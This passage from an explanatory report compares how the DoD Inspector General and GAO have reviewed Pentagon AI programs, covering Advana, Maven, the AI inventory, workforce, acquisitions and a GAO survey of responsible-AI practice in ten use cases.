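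The CDAO reasonably argued that people who know a data source are better placed to write detailed rules for it, and the auditors found that users of the three systems they examined closely had built their own checks. But the CDAO couldn't show that users of the other 384 had done the same, and the DoD OIG had not asked it to write the rules alone. Its refusal to add a banner warning that data might be wrong is harder to defend, because the CDAO had just said that all its major sources contained errors, and a warning would not have required it to correct any of them.

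The department was already replacing Advana when the audit appeared. In January, the Department of War's memorandum *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) split Advana into three programs, including the War Data Platform, which is meant to supply standardized data to AI agents and other applications. In June, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said the platform had added dozens of data feeds in real time during the military operation Epic Fury, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026).

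In September 2026 the Department of War announced a clean audit opinion on the War Data Platform, covering November 17, 2025, to June 30, 2026. Independent examiners concluded that the platform's controls over financial reporting were well designed and worked. This was an improvement on fiscal year 2025, when the equivalent opinion on Advana was adverse, as a senior official confirmed in DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*.

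The DoD OIG's findings concern the nonfinancial systems, so the clean opinion does not resolve them. The opinion may mean that access controls have improved, because the CDAO had told the auditors that its reviews of privileged users were part of the same annual testing. It is not evidence that the CDAO has signed the 78 missing agreements or begun checking nonfinancial data.

### Maven and the 2026 follow-up

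Edwards had said in late 2024 that the DoD OIG would work on Maven the following year. The resulting report, DODIG-2026-055, dated February 10, 2026, is a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency integrated the program. The report is classified and the DoD OIG's website has no redacted version, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluators tested Maven's accuracy or reached favorable conclusions.

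The report's recommendations are among those that the DoD OIG said on June 29, 2026, it would revisit. The follow-up covers open recommendations on AI policy and procedures from five reports:

- DODIG-2023-116, on the defense intelligence agencies' use of human language technology, August 21, 2023 (classified)
- DODIG-2025-039, on the CDAO, November 14, 2024
- DODIG-2025-172, an advisory on the department's development and use of quantum technologies, September 25, 2025
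- DODIG-2026-040, another advisory from the same quantum evaluation, January 8, 2026
- DODIG-2026-055, on Maven, February 10, 2026 (classified)

The DoD Office of Inspector General (OIG) does not explain why it included the two quantum advisories. Their recommendations may overlap with AI policy, or the OIG may have grouped them for convenience because some of the same offices are responsible for both AI and quantum technology.

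All five reports come from evaluations. The follow-up leaves out the audits of the Defense Digital Service and Advana, although both had recommendations that the CDAO had not carried out. Its stated aim is to establish the status of existing recommendations, so it may produce little new evidence about how well the department's AI works. As of August 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General's project page had only the announcement.

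## The inspector general's AI priorities compared with GAO's audits

Each fall the DoD OIG publishes a list of the department's most serious management problems and a plan for its upcoming reviews. AI had no heading of its own in the fiscal year 2026 list. GAO has examined several subjects that the DoD OIG's published AI reviews do not cover, including the AI workforce, AI purchases, and how far project teams apply the department's responsible AI tenets.

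### The yearly challenges report and the oversight plan

The law requires every inspector general to write an annual statement on the agency's "most serious management and performance challenges," and the Defense Department must include its inspector general's statement in its annual financial report. The DoD OIG bases the statement on its own research and past reviews, the work of other oversight bodies, congressional hearings, officials' views and issues raised in the media. The editions for fiscal years 2018 to 2020 list GAO's work among these sources, so GAO's findings can influence what the inspector general prioritizes.

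AI fit naturally under the eighth challenge in the DoD OIG's *FY 2024 Top DoD Management and Performance Challenges*, "Accelerating the Transformation to a Data-Centric Organization." *FY 2025 Top DoD Management and Performance Challenges* included chapters on allies, critical infrastructure, financial management, military families and the future force. None of the seven headings in *Fiscal Year 2026 Top DoD Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) mentions AI or data. The closest is "Ensuring Responsive and Responsible Modernization and Procurement."

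The newest list, the first since Platte Moring became inspector general, came out in November 2026. The office ranked eliminating fraud and achieving a clean financial audit among the department's most pressing challenges, according to Sampson's *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* (2026). The department had failed its ninth consecutive audit a few days earlier.

Headings are a rough measure of attention, because a chapter on procurement can still discuss AI at length. But the DoD OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Oversight Plan* (2025) also uses the seven challenge headings to group planned and ongoing projects, so any AI project has to go under another subject. The office chooses projects by weighing its legal obligations, earlier reviews, the department's priorities, the list of challenges and its resources. An optional review of AI therefore competes for staff with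 reviews that Congress has ordered.

The plan is also only a statement of intent, since the DoD OIG refines each project's title, objective and methods before starting it. The office can add projects during the year in response to new laws, hotline complaints or outside requests.

### AI projects after the 2024 evaluation

When the DoD OIG published its evaluation of the CDAO in November 2024, Robert Storch, then the inspector general, called it "an important first step" in assessing the department's AI efforts and said he expected more work to follow. The office had, however, already made 34 recommendations in its 2020 audit. It has since finished a classified evaluation of Maven, in February 2026, and announced at least two other AI projects.

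A joint evaluation by the inspectors general of the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency (NSA) is to assess whether the NSA's use of AI in signals intelligence (intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic signals) follows department and intelligence community guidance, according to Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML*. Given the subject, the public may never see much of the result.

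The other concerns the U.S. Military Entrance Processing Command, which screens recruits. On September 29, 2025, the DoD OIG announced that it would determine how effectively the command had developed AI and introduced it into medical prescreening. This comes closer to examining whether an AI tool works than anything in the 2020 audit or the 2024 evaluation. A bad tool could turn away healthy applicants or miss serious conditions.

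Neither project appears in the DoD OIG's June 2026 follow-up, but both may have been finished, because the follow-up would also omit a finished report with no open recommendations. The DoD OIG had said only that it would consider evaluating AI acquisition, and the follow-up includes no such evaluation. GAO has since examined some aspects of AI acquisition.

### How GAO's reviews begin

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so the Secretary of Defense does not supervise it. Its main reviews of Pentagon AI all began with requests from Congress. In reports accompanying the annual defense bills, committees called for GAO's 2022 report on AI strategies and inventory, its 2023 report on the AI workforce and its 2026 report on responsible AI. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis asked for the review that became GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The DoD OIG, by contrast, opened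 its evaluation of the CDAO on its own initiative.

A request from Congress gives GAO an interested audience, but the resulting review can take a long time. The acquisitions review ran from October 2024 to April 2026, and the responsible AI review took more than two years. The DoD OIG finished its evaluation of the CDAO in less than a year.

Like the DoD OIG, GAO cannot order the department to change anything. But GAO explains on its website why it has closed a recommendation or left it open, so readers can check its follow-up more easily than they can with the DoD OIG's 2021 compendium.

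### Strategies, inventory and collaboration

GAO published its first broad review of the Defense Department's AI management, GAO-22-105834, on March 30, 2022. It was the public version of a sensitive report issued the previous month. GAO reviewed laws and strategies, interviewed officials and surveyed organizations across the department. It found that the department's nine AI-related strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks of adopting AI. The department's AI inventory left out classified activities, and there was no overall plan for completing it. The department was still preparing guidance on each organization's responsibilities.

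The department agreed with all seven recommendations. GAO has closed six of them as implemented:

| What GAO asked for | Status | The department's response |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on making AI strategies comprehensive | Closed | A new strategy in November 2023, with implementation guidance |
| Procedures for reviewing the AI strategy | Closed | An annual review process, in guidance from March 2024 |
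| A roadmap for the AI inventory and budget data | Closed | A roadmap prepared for the White House budget office |
| Guidance on outcomes, accountability and performance indicators | Closed | Goals in the 2023 strategy and a process for choosing indicators |
| A roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation | Closed | A merger of key parts into Advana, then a switch to other tools |
| A timeline and guidance for common AI terminology | Closed | A memorandum on terminology in September 2023 |
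| Guidance on roles in AI collaboration | Open | A charter in November 2024, with a further directive still to come |

In August 2026, officials told GAO they were still working on the further directive and updates to the charter. They expected to finish by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

Closing a recommendation didn't always solve the underlying problem. GAO had asked for a plan to build a complete inventory and closed the recommendation when it received a plan. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases (specific scenarios in which someone uses AI) by February 2026. They said the actual total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In 2019, the DoD OIG's auditors had collected a list of 446 AI projects. The department has hardly cut back on AI since then,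 so either the two lists cover different things or the newer one is incomplete.

Outsiders have little chance of finding out which. Most executive branch agencies must publish an inventory of their AI use cases, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in its acquisitions report. To choose purchases for that review, GAO had to work with defense officials and use a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. A separate GAO review of whether agencies' reporting on AI was comprehensive and accurate left out the Defense Department because GAO had recently issued other reports on AI there.

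GAO also closed its terminology recommendation, citing the 2023 memorandum and officials' statement that they would base their AI terms on a glossary from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A year later, the DoD OIG was still asking the CDAO to define key AI terms in formal policy. GAO found that the department's workforce plans still used inconsistent terms after the memorandum, including "innovation workforce" and "digital talent."

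The department's basic definition of AI has been more stable. Its 2018 strategy described AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, and GAO's October 2026 report attributes the same core definition to the department. The DoD CIO defended this wording against the auditors in 2020, but keeping it hasn't produced a reliable count.

### Workforce and acquisitions

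In December 2023, GAO reported that the Defense Department could not fully identify its AI workers or the jobs that needed AI skills. The department had defined AI work roles, but it had not assigned anyone to mark those roles in its personnel systems, develop a qualification program and update its guidance. Without fully identifying these workers and jobs, it could not properly forecast how many AI specialists it would need.

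The department partly agreed with the three recommendations. Officials argued that GAO had confused the process for identifying work roles with the one for occupational series, the government's standard job categories. According to Vincent, GAO answered that it had followed federal and department guidance and that officials had never explained the alleged confusion. The department later fully accepted the first recommendation and planned to label AI work roles by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. As of September 2025, GAO considered one recommendation partially addressed and the other two open.

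The acquisitions report covers 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Defense Department. GAO found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms secured rights to data or what testing to require. Pentagon officials said they were not ready to share such lessons with other agencies because department policy did not require anyone to collect them. The department agreed to change the policy. An earlier GAO report, covered by Airforce Technology, found that the department lacked guidance for acquiring AI.

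GAO chose the four purchases for variety, so the results can't show how common a problem is, and four is far too few to judge the department's purchasing record.

### A survey of responsible AI in ten projects

GAO's most direct evidence on responsible AI is in GAO-27-107837, published on October 14, 2026. GAO examined whether the CDAO and the components were carrying out the department's six responsible AI tenets, for which the department had set out 64 lines of effort in 2022.

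GAO surveyed ten components between June 12 and August 14, 2025, and asked each about one AI use case. The components were the department's five military services, two intelligence agencies (the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency), two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The use cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence.

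All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The answers about the use cases themselves were less encouraging:

- Four respondents reported that the requirements for their project were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. The other seven said that someone would.
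- Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said they had not.

According to EconoTimes, the four respondents behind the first result said that no requirements for their case, meaning the specifications developers must meet, matched the tenets. The tenets were therefore not part of what those developers had to deliver. This does not establish that the four systems were unsafe, because a team could leave the tenets out of its specifications and still test its system carefully.

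The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a model can perform well in testing and then fail when conditions change. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that is years from deployment may reasonably not know yet who will monitor its system. Czyz also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department has said its staff should implement the tenets, but they are not rules.

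Two components described obstacles that a stricter rule wouldn't remove. The Marine Corps said responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data, algorithms or characteristics of contractors' proprietary models, Bot Mutiny reports. The Air Force's problem starts with the contract, since a project team can hardly audit a model if the department never bought the right to inspect it.

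GAO warned that its sample cannot show how widely the findings apply. The ten use cases are less than 3% of the 378 that the department had reported. Even if GAO had picked them at random, a result of four in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true share. Officials were also describing their own projects and may have wanted to make their work look good. The survey ended before the department issued its January 2026 AI strategy, so it cannot show whether that strategy changed practice.

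GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Working Council, which is meant to help components solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said that during the gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from other components while setting up its own governance.

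The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was also understaffed. A 2023 memo had authorized ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring. In April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as incomplete.

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter that sets out its responsibilities and how often it meets, and that the CDAO address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR, though eight days was too short to expect much. The department's agreement on staffing seems at odds with its officials' prediction that the jobs would stay empty. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department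 to carry out the older recommendations on collaboration and the workforce.

### Hegseth's case for speed

In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles that last months or years unacceptable. He said military AI would be a race and that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment," NPR reports. By alignment he presumably meant how closely AI systems behave as people intend. The January strategy expressed the same urgency. It also said that responsible AI should use models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, according to GAO.

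Hegseth is right that delay can lead to deaths if an adversary fields a useful system first, and a council can become one more committee that holds projects up. GAO did not measure how much time the tenets added to teams' work or compare the performance of systems that followed them with those that did not, so its survey cannot show how much caution is worth the delay.

But the department pursued responsible AI partly to speed up adoption. According to its 2022 plan, people would take up AI faster if they trusted it. The components' complaints also suggest that too little coordination can waste time. The Air Force, for example, struggled to get other organizations' methods. A charter and seven more staff would cost little for a department that has invested billions of dollars in AI.

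Monitoring after deployment matters even if Hegseth is right about speed, because a department that accepts more risk beforehand has more need to notice failures afterward. Three of the ten respondents could not say whether anyone would monitor for failures.

### Which body has examined what

The table lists each body's main published AI reviews by topic. A dash means that none of that body's main reviews focused on the topic.

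| Topic | DoD OIG | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | 2020 and 2024 | 2022 |
| Inventory | 2020 | 2022 |
| Security of AI projects | 2020 | — |
| Policy and responsibilities | 2020 and 2024 | 2022 |
| Acquisition | Dropped from the 2024 evaluation | 2026, with four Pentagon purchases |
| Workforce | — | 2023 |
| Responsible AI practice | — | 2026, with ten use cases |
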